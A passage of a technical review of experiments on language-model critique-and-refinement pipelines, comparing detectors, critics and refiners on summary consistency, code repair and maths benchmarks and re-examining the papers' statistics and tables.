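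This agrees with the GPT-4 results of Wadhwa and colleagues. Capable models benefit from separating critique from refinement but don't need a separate detector. The case for a detector is stronger with small models, but it depends on comparisons with baselines that failed in training.

### Dividing the work or changing the model

Moving detection and critique from GPT-4o to Claude, with GPT-4o still refining, changed the scores by −0.5, −0.5 and +0.8 points. If using a separate model for these steps helped in itself, the scores should have risen, but on average they did not.

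The recommended combination beat a pipeline with GPT-4o in every role by 3.2 points on the interviews, 0.8 on the meetings and 1.0 on UltraChat. But it used more than one model or copy at every step, so the gain could come from the extra attempts. Its critic accounts for much of the improvement. Without any detector, two copies of Claude as critic and two of GPT-4o as refiner scored 81.7, 86.7 and 80.8 on the three datasets. Adding the debate between detectors raised each score by 0.7 points.

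A more detailed comparison in the appendix lets readers separate the quality of each model from any benefit of using different ones. Wan and colleagues kept the mixed detector and varied the critic and refiner. Two copies of one model supplied the critiques, and a single model refined the summaries. The scores below are averages for the interviews and meetings, where the original summaries scored 78.3.

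| | GPT-4o refines | Claude refines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o critiques | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Claude critiques | 84.6 | 82.8 |

Claude's critiques led to better revisions with either refiner, and GPT-4o was the better refiner with either set of critiques, so pairing Claude as critic with GPT-4o as refiner gives the top score. The two combinations with the same model in both roles average 83.0 and the two with different models average 83.2, so using different models adds almost nothing by itself.

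Claude's advantage as a critic is hard to explain by its ability to find errors, because with the mixed detector, GPT-4o's selected critiques named the error the linguist had identified slightly more often. Claude may have suggested better fixes, or done less harm when the detector flagged a correct sentence. Nearly all of the benefit was on the interviews. With GPT-4o refining, Claude's critiques raised the score from 79.6 to 82.1 on the interviews and from 86.9 to 87.0 on the meetings.

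These comparisons concern the critic and the refiner. Other models wrote the *TofuEval* summaries, so neither GPT-4o nor Claude was correcting its own draft. This experiment can't rule out that a separate critic might help more when the alternative is a generator that overlooks its own errors.

The statistical evidence for the recommended combination is also weak. MiniCheck's scores showed no significant advantage on any dataset over the other arrangements that included a critique. On UltraChat, they showed no significant improvement even over the original summaries, although GPT-4's ratings did.

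The way the researchers chose the combination may have inflated its results on the interviews and meetings. They chose the critic using separate validation data, but they seem to have chosen the refiner using the test summaries, because the comparison they picked it from contains the same scores, 82.4 and 87.4, as the final results. They did not use UltraChat to choose the combination, and on that dataset it beat the simpler combination of Claude, Claude and GPT-4o by only 0.2 points.

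In a blind test on 25 revised interview summaries, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.46 with GPT-4's scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. This is similar to what researchers have found for other automatic judges, and too weak to make score differences of a tenth of a point reliable.

### Debating a text and choosing between drafts

Models debating a yes-or-no verdict can stop when they agree, but models debating a critique or summary can keep producing different wordings indefinitely. Wan and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, each model reads the other's text and rewrites its own. In the other, each model writes one draft, then both vote for the best and discuss their votes until they agree.

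Choosing was generally better than rewriting. Two copies of GPT-4o named the right error in 69.5% of cases when they chose between their critiques, but in only 62.1% when they rewrote them after reading each other's. Rewriting also lowered the average score of summaries that Claude revised, from 82.8 with one copy working alone to 79.1 with two copies that kept rewriting, less than a point above the original summaries. GPT-4o was the exception. Its score rose from 84.6 to 85.2 with rewriting, but it showed no such gain with a different set of critiques.

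Rewriting the refiner's first draft may do harm because that draft has already fixed most of the problems the critique identified. Each further change is therefore less likely to fix an error and more likely to damage a correct sentence. Choosing between drafts leaves their text unchanged, so the worst outcome is picking the weaker one.

However, the models were not especially good at choosing. The researchers took cases in which linguists had judged only one of five summaries consistent, and mixed that summary with faulty ones. In the easiest version, GPT-4o and Claude together picked the right summary 92.3% of the time for the interviews and 81.3% for the meetings, and two copies of Claude did equally well. With the most faulty alternatives, the mixed pair's accuracy fell to 45.5% and 62.5%, while taking the summary with the highest MiniCheck score gave 53.3% and 76.7%. Judging by the percentages,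 each test probably had only about 30 cases, so one case can move a score by three points or more.

A second draft also helps only if it differs from the first, and the researchers observed that copies of the same model tend to write nearly the same thing. Adding a second copy of GPT-4o in the final step raised the score by 0.3 points on the interviews and 0.4 on the meetings.

Adding a third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did not improve the recommended combination, which gives each step to the models that did it best. With Gemini in the detection debate, the average score for interviews and meetings was 84.7, compared with 84.9 without it. When GPT-4o and Claude shared all three steps, adding Gemini to each step raised the score from 83.5 to 84.2, still below the recommended combination's score.

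The same methods produced mixed results on 100 long answers to questions from an online forum. When the models had the supporting documents, the recommended combination scored 82.0 on MiniCheck and GPT-4o in every role scored 80.1, up from 76.7 for the original answers. Without the documents, GPT-4o in every role did better, scoring 71.9 on a different measure, VeriScore, compared with 70.2 for the recommended combination and 62.8 for the original answers. VeriScore used GPT-4o to check the claims, which may have favoured GPT-4o's own revisions. Both arrangements clearly improved the answers, but the differences between them are small for 100 examples.

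## Experiments that change the critic and keep the refiner

Wan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude as the critic, but the two models were close in ability. Developers often choose between less equal models, such as a cheap critic for an expensive generator or the reverse. The most direct way to test these choices is to keep the same refiner and change only the critic.

### Three refiners and nine critics

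Wadhwa and colleagues ran their pipeline with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 as refiners and varied the critic. Besides their own Llama critics and GPT-4, they tried three older critics: Shepherd (13 billion parameters), UltraCM (13 billion) and SelFee (7 and 13 billion). Shepherd's developers did not release the model, so the researchers used a copy that others had trained on the same data. The three older critics were trained to assess the overall quality of a response and commented on the summary as a whole, while the Llama and GPT-4 critics commented on one flagged sentence at a time.

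The table gives the share of *TofuEval* summaries that won and lost the direct comparison with the original. The refiners have no extra training except in the last row.

| Critic | Llama 2 refines | Llama 3 refines | GPT-4 refines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | 3% won, 9% lost | 6% won, 4% lost | 10% won, 3% lost |
| UltraCM | 4% won, 12% lost | 5% won, 5% lost | 8% won, 1% lost |
| SelFee 7B | 3% won, 41% lost | 15% won, 21% lost | 20% won, 9% lost |
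| SelFee 13B | 5% won, 40% lost | 12% won, 31% lost | 19% won, 10% lost |
| The refiner's own model | 3% won, 10% lost | 16% won, 3% lost | 21% won, 2% lost |
| Fine-tuned copy of that model | 8% won, 17% lost | 16% won, 2% lost | – |
| Fine-tuned critic and fine-tuned refiner | 13% won, 4% lost | 17% won, 1% lost | – |

(The paper prints SelFee 7B's losses with GPT-4 as 0.9, but the three shares add up to 1 only if the figure is 0.09.)

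The older critics often commented on the wrong things. One summary included a detail missing from its source, that NASA's Curiosity rover would study the geology and climate of Mars. The fine-tuned Llama 3 critic flagged this detail. Shepherd's feedback was instead to add the exact landing date and make the summary longer than 50 words, although 50 words was the limit. UltraCM's feedback was to make the style more exciting, and SelFee 7B's was to add more about the Boy Scouts and Olympic athletes. A refiner that follows such advice adds material, which can introduce new errors.

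The fine-tuned critics differed from the older ones in several ways, including their base models and whether they were given one sentence at a time, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. It does show that a critic built to judge general quality is a poor substitute for one that checks for unsupported claims.

The UltraChat results include exceptions to Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that their form of feedback gave the largest gains on every measure, dataset and model. With GPT-4 refining, SelFee 7B's critiques raised GPT-4's rating by 0.44 and won 21% of comparisons, while GPT-4's own critiques raised it by 0.21 and won 18%. But SelFee's critiques led to losses in 11% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-4's, and raised AlignScore less. A developer who cares more about avoiding new errors than about the average score would still choose GPT-4's critiques.

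### A better critic with a poor refiner

The same poor critiques from SelFee 13B did much more damage when the refiner was weaker. They led to losses in 10% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the refiner, 31% when it was Llama 3 and 40% when it was Llama 2. GPT-4 may have ignored more of the bad suggestions, or it may have followed them without adding false claims. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

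Llama 2 made summaries worse when it followed its own critiques, with 3% wins and 10% losses, partly because the critiques rarely named the right error. A fine-tuned critic named the right error far more often, but the revisions still lost more often than they won, by 17% to 8%. Wins and losses both rose, probably because the fine-tuned critic found fault with more sentences, which led to more edits. Wins exceeded losses only when the researchers fine-tuned the refiner as well.

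Larger suggested edits may have made the refiner's task harder. In the 50 critiques the researchers examined from each critic, the fine-tuned Llama 2 critic proposed replacing a whole sentence 38% of the time. The figure was 16% for both GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Llama 3 critic, which more often proposed replacing a phrase.

On UltraChat, however, changing the critic accounted for most of Llama 2's improvement. Its own critiques led to 2% wins and 32% losses, while those from the fine-tuned critic led to 11% wins and 8% losses. Fine-tuning the refiner as well didn't help, giving 7% wins and 9% losses.

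Llama 3 could use advice fairly well without extra training, and it gained from a fine-tuned critic of its own size. On *TofuEval*, the gain in GPT-4's rating rose from 0.27 to 0.39, although the share of wins stayed at 16%. On UltraChat, wins rose from 8% to 18%. The critic with different weights beat the refiner's own model, but it had also learned from GPT-4's examples. A fair test of separation would need a second critic with the same training and the refiner's weights.

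### How much detail the refiner needs

Wadhwa and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 critic to report only the location of an error. For the library summary, this critic would return "Councillor Price" without explaining the error or naming the correct person. A Llama 3 model that had not been fine-tuned then revised the summaries, as it did with the full critiques.

| Critique | *TofuEval* rating | *TofuEval* wins | UltraChat rating | UltraChat wins |
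|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | +0.19 | 13% | +0.04 | 8% |
| Location, explanation and suggested fix | +0.39 | 16% | +0.19 | 18% |

The extra detail produced about eight more wins on TofuEval and 27 more on UltraChat, and both differences were statistically significant. On TofuEval, even the untrained Llama 3 critic, which explained its objections, did better than the trained critic that gave only the location.

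The experiment adds the explanation and the fix together, so it can't show which of them helped. If most of the improvement came from the fix, the critic was in effect writing the correction and the refiner was only inserting it. That would fit the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose models often failed to act on accurate feedback that didn't include the answer. Testing the explanation without the fix would settle this.

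### Pairings without results

These experiments leave out some of the most useful combinations. GPT-4 never wrote critiques for a Llama refiner, so the results don't show whether better critiques could have made Llama 2 an effective refiner. The experiments also didn't pair a fine-tuned Llama critic with GPT-4 as the refiner. That critic might be a cheap replacement for GPT-4 as a critic, because it named the right error almost as often when MiniCheck screened the sentences, although it rejected fewer false alarms.

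*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of pairings. Five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, wrote responses and revised them after reading another model's critique. GPT-4 then compared each revision with the original. The score is the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred, with ties counting as half, so 50 means no overall preference. These critics were baselines for the critics that the researchers trained.

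| Critic | Summaries | Dialogue | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the model just revises | 77.6 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.4 | 83.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.7 | 78.4 | 66.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.3 | 82.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4 | 75.8 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| Auto-J 13B | 85.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| UltraCM 13B | 72.6 | 53.9 | 65.2 |

For summaries, four of the seven critics led to worse results than no critique. Size did not reliably predict how well a critic did, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Success on one task also did little to predict success on another. Auto-J, a model built to evaluate responses, came second on summaries and second to last on dialogue, while Llama 2 7B came last on summaries and first on dialogue.

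These scores measure GPT-4's general preference, not factual consistency, so a revision could score well by being fuller or better organised even if it added an unsupported claim. Yu and colleagues also averaged over the five generators, and some critics were the same model as one of the generators, so the table mixes self-critique with separate critique. Unlike Wadhwa and colleagues' critic swaps, the table includes a control in which the same refiner revises without a critique. Several critics did no better than this control.

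### Stronger critics for computer code

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of stronger critics in code repair. The study had a model write a program and ran it on a set of tests. If the program failed, a feedback model read it and the error message and explained the failure, and the first model then wrote a repair. The tests served as the detector and raised no false alarms, so correct programs never went to the critic and the damage rate was zero.

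On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from its own feedback compared with writing the same number of fresh programs. It did better with feedback from GPT-4 than with either of those methods. Code Llama, a smaller open model, also improved with feedback from a stronger model, and on the easier HumanEval problems it gained more from GPT-4's feedback than from GPT-3.5's. These gains held for every number of programs tested. However, the comparison counted programs and left out the cost of the feedback. A developer with access to GPT-4 could also have it write the program directly.

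Olausson and colleagues then compared GPT-4's feedback with that of human programmers. Sixteen participants explained what was wrong with 40 programs written by GPT-4 that had failed the tests. Each program received two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. The table gives the share of repairs that passed.

| Problem difficulty | GPT-4's feedback | Human feedback | Difference |
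|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% | 19.6 points |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% | 26.3 points |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% | 11.0 points |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 points |

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the participants' 80. Only two of the participants' explanations contained code or pseudocode, so they were not simply writing the solution. They were slightly more likely than GPT-4 to suggest large changes. Seven of their explanations also expressed uncertainty, while none of GPT-4's did, and this may have helped the refiner weight them appropriately.

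GPT-4 was the refiner throughout, so its own feedback had been limiting its refinements. The exact rates are a poor guide to current models, which find programming errors far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023. Summaries have no check as dependable as a set of tests, so a stronger critic of summaries also has to make up for a weaker detector.

### A small critic for a large generator

A smaller critic can find a generator's errors better than the generator itself can. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to review maths solutions one step at a time and stop at the first error. The critic learned first from 4,500 long critiques written by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, then through reinforcement learning on about 40,000 human-labelled solutions.

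The generator revised a solution only if the critic judged it wrong. The next table gives the results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the shares of problems that the paper reports.

| Generator | Critic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Untrained 7B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
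| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepCritic 7B | 74.0% | 77.2% | 17.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Untrained 7B | 77.0% | 76.2% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | DeepCritic 7B | 77.0% | 82.0% | 30.4% | 2.6% |

The untrained critic lowered the accuracy of both generators. With the larger one, the critic's repair rate was more than twice its damage rate, but accuracy still fell because the generator had over three right answers for every wrong one. Training the critic greatly raised the repair rates and slightly reduced the damage. With the trained critic, the larger generator fixed 30% of its wrong answers and the smaller one fixed 18%.

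DeepCritic was smaller than the 72-billion-parameter model but better at finding errors. On benchmarks that test whether a model can locate the first wrong step, it averaged 67.1, compared with 54.6 for the large model and 34.1 for its untrained version. Yang and colleagues did not report a control in which the 72-billion-parameter model criticised its own solutions, so the results don't show how much of the five-point gain needed a separate critic.

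Another of their critics, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error and went on to solve the problem. The 72-billion-parameter generator reached 83.4% with this critic, more than with DeepCritic. But it could copy the critic's answers, so Yang and colleagues reported these results separately. The same problem could affect any experiment in which the critic is good at the task itself, because the critic can help by supplying answers instead of useful criticism.

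### Critics that are weaker at the task

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested critics that had no special training and were much less capable than the generator. The strong model answered, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. In the main pair, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) was the generator and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) was the critic.

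With a single attempt, accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, a gain of about three questions out of 198. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. A second pair, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition maths problems, a gain of two problems. The smaller model alone solved only 40% of them. Because the GPQA and maths gains are so small, only the IFEval result is clearly more than chance.

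Jin and colleagues also left out the control in which the strong model works alone, either criticising its own answers or revising them without a critique. Their baseline was a fresh answer, which takes one call to the strong model, while each revised answer takes two calls to the strong model and one to the weak model. They compared equal numbers of final answers, so the setup with a critic always used more computation.

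The next table uses the same results to compare each run that used a critic with a run that sampled twice as many fresh answers, so that both make the same number of calls to the strong model. A problem counts as solved if any of the final answers is right.

| Calls to the strong model | GPQA, fresh | GPQA, with critic | IFEval, fresh | IFEval, with critic | Maths, fresh | Maths, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
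| 2 | 62.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 72.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 66.7% | 72.3% | 79.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| 16 | 83.8% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The critic's advantage on IFEval remains after this adjustment. On GPQA it appears only at the highest budget, and on the maths problems it disappears. But this measure favours fresh answers, because they get twice as many chances to be right. A deployed system also couldn't use it, because the system would need to know which answer in the set is right. On multiple-choice questions, even changing answers at random raises the score, since sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 99% of the time.

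Jin and colleagues also tried to measure how much critique quality matters. For each question, they looked for a "best" critique, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "worst" critique, which had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then gave the chosen critique to the strong model with each of its first answers. Choosing critiques this way requires knowing the correct answers, so the "best" results rely on a form of oracle feedback.

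With four final answers on GPQA, the best critiques gave 80.3%, fresh answers without any critique gave 74.8% and the worst critiques gave 68.2%, so a bad critique was worse than none. On IFEval, fresh answers gave 72.3%, the worst critiques gave 81.6% and giving each answer its own critique gave 84.6%. Most of the gain on IFEval remained with the worst critiques, so it may have come from the chance to reread the instructions and try again, which the strong model could do without a critic.

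However, some of the "worst" critiques may have been ordinary, because for many questions no critique would have spoiled a right answer. The one-attempt figures are also hard to interpret, because the best and worst critiques should be the same when there is only one to choose from, yet the paper reports 73.8% for the best and 68.3% for the worst on IFEval.

### When a weaker critic can help

A weaker critic needs to be accurate about the type of error it is checking for, but it doesn't need to be able to do the whole task. DeepCritic met this condition for maths, but UltraCM and Shepherd did not for factual consistency. *CritICL* (2026) supports this indirectly. Its method gives a model critiques of a weaker model's mistakes before the model answers a question. Critiques that matched the likely type of mistake helped more than generic critiques by a GPT model or critiques with shuffled labels.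 The method adds examples to the prompt and does not revise a draft, so its results may not apply to refiners.

The refiner also has to be able to use good advice and reject bad advice, which is easier when it can check the advice. If a critic wrongly claims that a text exceeds its word limit, the refiner can count the words, but it may not know enough chemistry to spot a wrong objection to a chemistry answer. This could explain why bad critiques did harm on GPQA but not on IFEval. A refiner working on summaries can check each objection against the document, so a weak critic should do less harm. But Llama 2's results show that the document is not enough if the refiner can't use it well.

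Finally, the output must contain errors that the refiner could fix if the critic pointed them out. Phi-4 got more questions wrong on GPQA than on IFEval, but gained much less on GPQA. In the code experiment, human feedback increased the number of successful repairs most on problems of medium difficulty. On the easiest problems, GPT-4 already made many repairs with its own feedback, and on the hardest it usually failed even with human feedback.

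Above a certain generator accuracy, too few errors remain for the critic to help. DeepCritic's rates with the large generator put that limit at 92%. A summary critic with the same rates for individual sentences would barely improve the consistency of GPT-3.5-Turbo's interview summaries, where 91.2% of sentences were already consistent. With a generator that got 95% of its sentences right, the same critic would introduce more errors than it removed.

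## Experiments that train critics

A specialist critic can learn by copying critiques from a stronger model, or by writing its own and receiving a reward when they lead to a better revision. Copying is simpler, but it trains the critic to imitate the stronger model's critiques whether or not they help. Rewarding better revisions targets the result directly, but the critic may learn to get the reward in ways that have little to do with good criticism.

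### Copying a stronger model's critiques

Wadhwa and colleagues trained their Llama critics to imitate feedback from GPT-4, a method known as distillation.

1. Llama 2 7B summarised interviews from MediaSum, the collection behind the interviews in *TofuEval*, and texts from UltraChat. This produced 1,344 interview summaries and 1,072 UltraChat summaries for training.
2. MiniCheck checked every sentence. The researchers kept only summaries with at least one flagged sentence to train the full pipeline's critic. About half the summaries counted as correct, so roughly 1,250 should have remained.
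3. GPT-4 read each document and summary with the list of seven error types. For each error, it returned the faulty words, the type, an explanation and a replacement.
4. A program turned these fields into prose with a fixed template. For the library summary, the result would be: "The document attributes the estimate to Councillor Ahmed. The error span is: 'Councillor Price'. To fix this, consider changing the span to 'Councillor Ahmed'."
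5. GPT-4 revised each summary using this feedback, which gave the refiner its own training examples.

The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Llama as the critic and another as the refiner. The critic learned to write the prose feedback for a single sentence without seeing the list of error types. Training changed only a small set of added weights and could run on three graphics cards.

With so few examples, the critic may have learned what a good critique looks like more than how to find errors. The training barely raised Llama 3's error-match rate, although it made a large difference to Llama 2's.

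A weakness of the third step is that the prompt stated that the summary was inconsistent, so GPT-4 had to find an error even where MiniCheck had flagged the summary wrongly. On *TofuEval*, only 54% of the sentences that MiniCheck flagged contained errors. If the rate was similar in the training data, many of the critiques described errors that did not exist, which would help explain why the trained critics so rarely disagreed with the detector.

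*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used imitation with newer models and far more data. The first of its two models writes scoring criteria for a particular answer. The second takes the answer and one criterion at a time, and produces a score, a reason, a suggestion and a revised answer. GPT-5 wrote the training examples for both models, about 43,000 sets of criteria and 1.18 million evaluations with revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same answers, and the researchers discarded any example on which the scores differed.

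The trained system improved 73.2% of answers to maths and other reasoning questions and made 6.7% worse. But GPT-5 was both the teacher and the judge, and it judged revisions by the same criterion that had guided them. A revision that met that criterion could therefore count as an improvement even if it introduced an error elsewhere. One model writes both the suggestion and the revision, so the result provides little evidence about separate critics.

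### Rewarding a critique for its revision

Xie and colleagues trained a model to critique computer programs, using a method they call CTRL. The critic and the generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, and training changes only the critic's weights. The training set has 18,820 programming problems, each with tests that a solution must pass.

Training starts with the model imitating critiques that it wrote itself with the help of hints, so it needs no stronger teacher. A program runs the tests on a draft solution and gives the model a hint based on the results. If the draft passes, the hint is that it is correct. If it fails every test, the hint is to start over. If it fails only some tests, the hint is an input with the expected and actual outputs. The model writes a critique using the hint, then learns to write the same critique without it.

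Next comes reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. For each draft, the critic writes eight critiques, and the generator revises the draft once for each. The reward *R* is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The program then compares each critique with the other seven by calculating its advantage:

A_i = (R_i − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the average reward of the eight critiques and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight revisions pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Each of the two successful critiques then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or 1.73. The table gives the values for other outcomes.

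| Revisions that pass | Advantage if the revision passes | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all the revisions pass or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that draft, so training concentrates on problems where the critique affects whether the revision passes. The last row shows how the method discourages critiques that damage correct drafts. If one critique in eight led the generator to break such a draft, that critique gets a large negative advantage. Xie and colleagues first tried training a second network to predict rewards, but its predictions were unstable.

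### Results on CodeContests

The table shows the results after at most one revision. All figures are percentages of all problems, so the share solved equals the original 7.88% plus repairs minus damage.

| Feedback | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88% | – | – |
| Test results only | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Self-critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Self-critique with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
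| GPT-4o as critic | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Critic after imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The fully trained critic outperformed GPT-4o and matched the original model when the original model could see the test results. The critic started with the generator's own weights, so its gain over self-critique came from the training, and a critic doesn't need to start from a different model to be useful.

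The critic trained only by imitation repaired more programs than self-critique but also broke more, so it solved no more problems overall. It was, however, better than the untrained model at judging whether a program was correct, with a macro-F1 of 68.6% compared with 61.2%. Reinforcement learning raised this only slightly, to 69.1%.

The separate F1 scores for passing and failing programs help to explain this. The paper gives the higher scores under "passed", but fewer than 8% of the drafts passed, so the labels must have been swapped if the critics judged those same drafts. With the labels corrected, the scores imply the following rates.

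| Critic | Wrong programs flagged | Right programs flagged | Flagged right programs then broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81% | 34% | 68% |
| After imitation | 96% | 63% | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 37% | 29% |

Imitation apparently taught the critic to judge almost every draft wrong. This improved its F1 score because most drafts were wrong, but it also sent nearly two-thirds of the correct programs for revision. The hints to start over when a draft failed every test may have made the damage worse. On problems this hard, a generator that starts over can easily replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

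Reinforcement learning nearly halved the false-alarm rate and made false alarms less harmful. Macro-F1 barely changed, so better verdicts alone would not have produced this result.

### A trained critic with a stronger generator

Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o, which on its own solved far more of the CodeContests problems. LiveCodeBench contains recent programming problems, and MBPP+ contains basic ones. The table shows the share of problems solved.

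| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 32.3% | 77.7% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.2% | 35.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 34.8% | 77.4% |
| Trained critic | 23.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |
| Trained critic, five rounds | 25.5% | 34.1% | 77.9% |

On CodeContests, the trained critic helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4o's own critiques, and further rounds widened the gap. On LiveCodeBench, it was a worse critic than both GPT-4o and its own untrained version. It had been the best critic on LiveCodeBench when the model it was trained with wrote the programs, so it may have learned to find that model's mistakes in particular. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it beat GPT-4o's self-critique by only about 0.4 points after one round.

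### Critique utility

Summaries have no tests to pass, so a reward for critiques of summaries needs another source. Yu and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They define the utility of a critique *c* as the probability that a revision *y* based on it is preferred to the original response *y*₀:

CU(c) = P(y preferred to y₀)

To estimate this, the generator writes five revisions for each critique. Qwen2.5-72B compares each revision with the original twice, reversing the order the second time to cancel any bias towards the response shown first. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The critique's utility is the mean of these ten scores, so six wins, two ties and two losses give 0.7.

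Yu and colleagues call their training method Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, or RCO. For each of 8,000 responses, the critic writes four critiques, which makes 320,000 comparisons in all. Training then pushes the critic towards a new distribution:

new probability of c ∝ old probability of c × exp(CU(c) ÷ β)

The constant β controls how strongly utility affects a critique's probability. If β is 0.5 and two critiques start out equally likely, one with a utility of 0.9 becomes 2.7 times as likely as one with a utility of 0.4.

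For comparison, the researchers also trained each critic on Qwen's preferences between critiques, judged without looking at the revisions. The next table gives the scores for summaries on the GPT-4 preference measure from the previous section.

| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.4 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.7 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
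| Llama 3 8B | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 85.6 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| UltraCM 13B | 72.6 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

Revision without any critique scored 77.6. The Llama 2 7B critic lowered that score before training and made almost no difference afterward. The other four trained critics did better than no critique, but Auto-J scored lower than it had before training. An untrained Llama 3 70B critic scored 87.8, and only the trained UltraCM scored higher. A developer who can afford a larger critic may therefore not need to train a small one.

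Training on utility beat training on preferred critiques for all five critics. A critique that looks good to a judge does not always help. In a study with human judges, people preferred the preference-trained critic's critiques to those from the untrained critics, but the revisions based on its critiques were no better.

The human judges also compared revisions of 40 summaries. They preferred revisions guided by the utility-trained Llama 3 8B critic in 57.5% of cases and those guided by the untrained version in 25%. Against the 70B critic, they preferred the trained 8B critic's revisions in 40% of cases and the 70B critic's in 15%, with the rest tied. The sample is small, but it suggests that the gains were not just a product of how GPT-4 judges summaries. However, neither GPT-4 nor the human judges measured factual consistency.

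### Rewarding the verdict as well

A reward based only on the revision doesn't directly teach the critic to recognise which answers are wrong. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied this problem on the GSM8K maths problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 critic with three different rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
- the change in correctness, which is 1 for a repair, −1 for damage and 0 otherwise
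- 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right and 0 for any wrong revision

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It damaged fewer right answers but hardly got better at repairing wrong ones. This similarity is expected because, for any given draft, the two rewards differ only by a constant and so rank its critiques in the same order.

The reward that gave only 0.2 for keeping a right answer made the critic too aggressive. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A critic that approves them all gets a reward of 80 × 0.2 = 16. If it objects to them all, and the generator repairs 30% of the wrong answers and breaks 20% of the right ones, then 64 right answers survive and 6 wrong ones become right. The reward rises to 64 × 0.2 + 6 × 1 = 18.8, while accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

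With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first stage rewards the critic for a correct verdict on the original answer. The second rewards it for a correct revision, adds a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and penalizes it for moving too far from what it learned in the first stage.

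The table shows the results with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as generator and critic. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts on MATH.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQUA | Verdicts, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Trained with CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Trained with Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

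Better verdicts were accompanied by better revisions on all three tests, although the lead on AQUA was less than one point. Removing either stage lowered accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter models, skipping verdict training reduced the MATH score from 48.6% to 47.6%, and skipping the revision stage reduced it to 45.9%.

Xi and colleagues also compared the critic with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to correct itself. SCoRe reached 56.5% on MATH, 1.9 points below the generator with a separate critic and 10.8 points above the generator alone. Training therefore seems to account for most of the gain, and using a separate critic for much less. The comparison isn't exact, because SCoRe trains the generator, while Critique-RL leaves it fixed and adds a second model.

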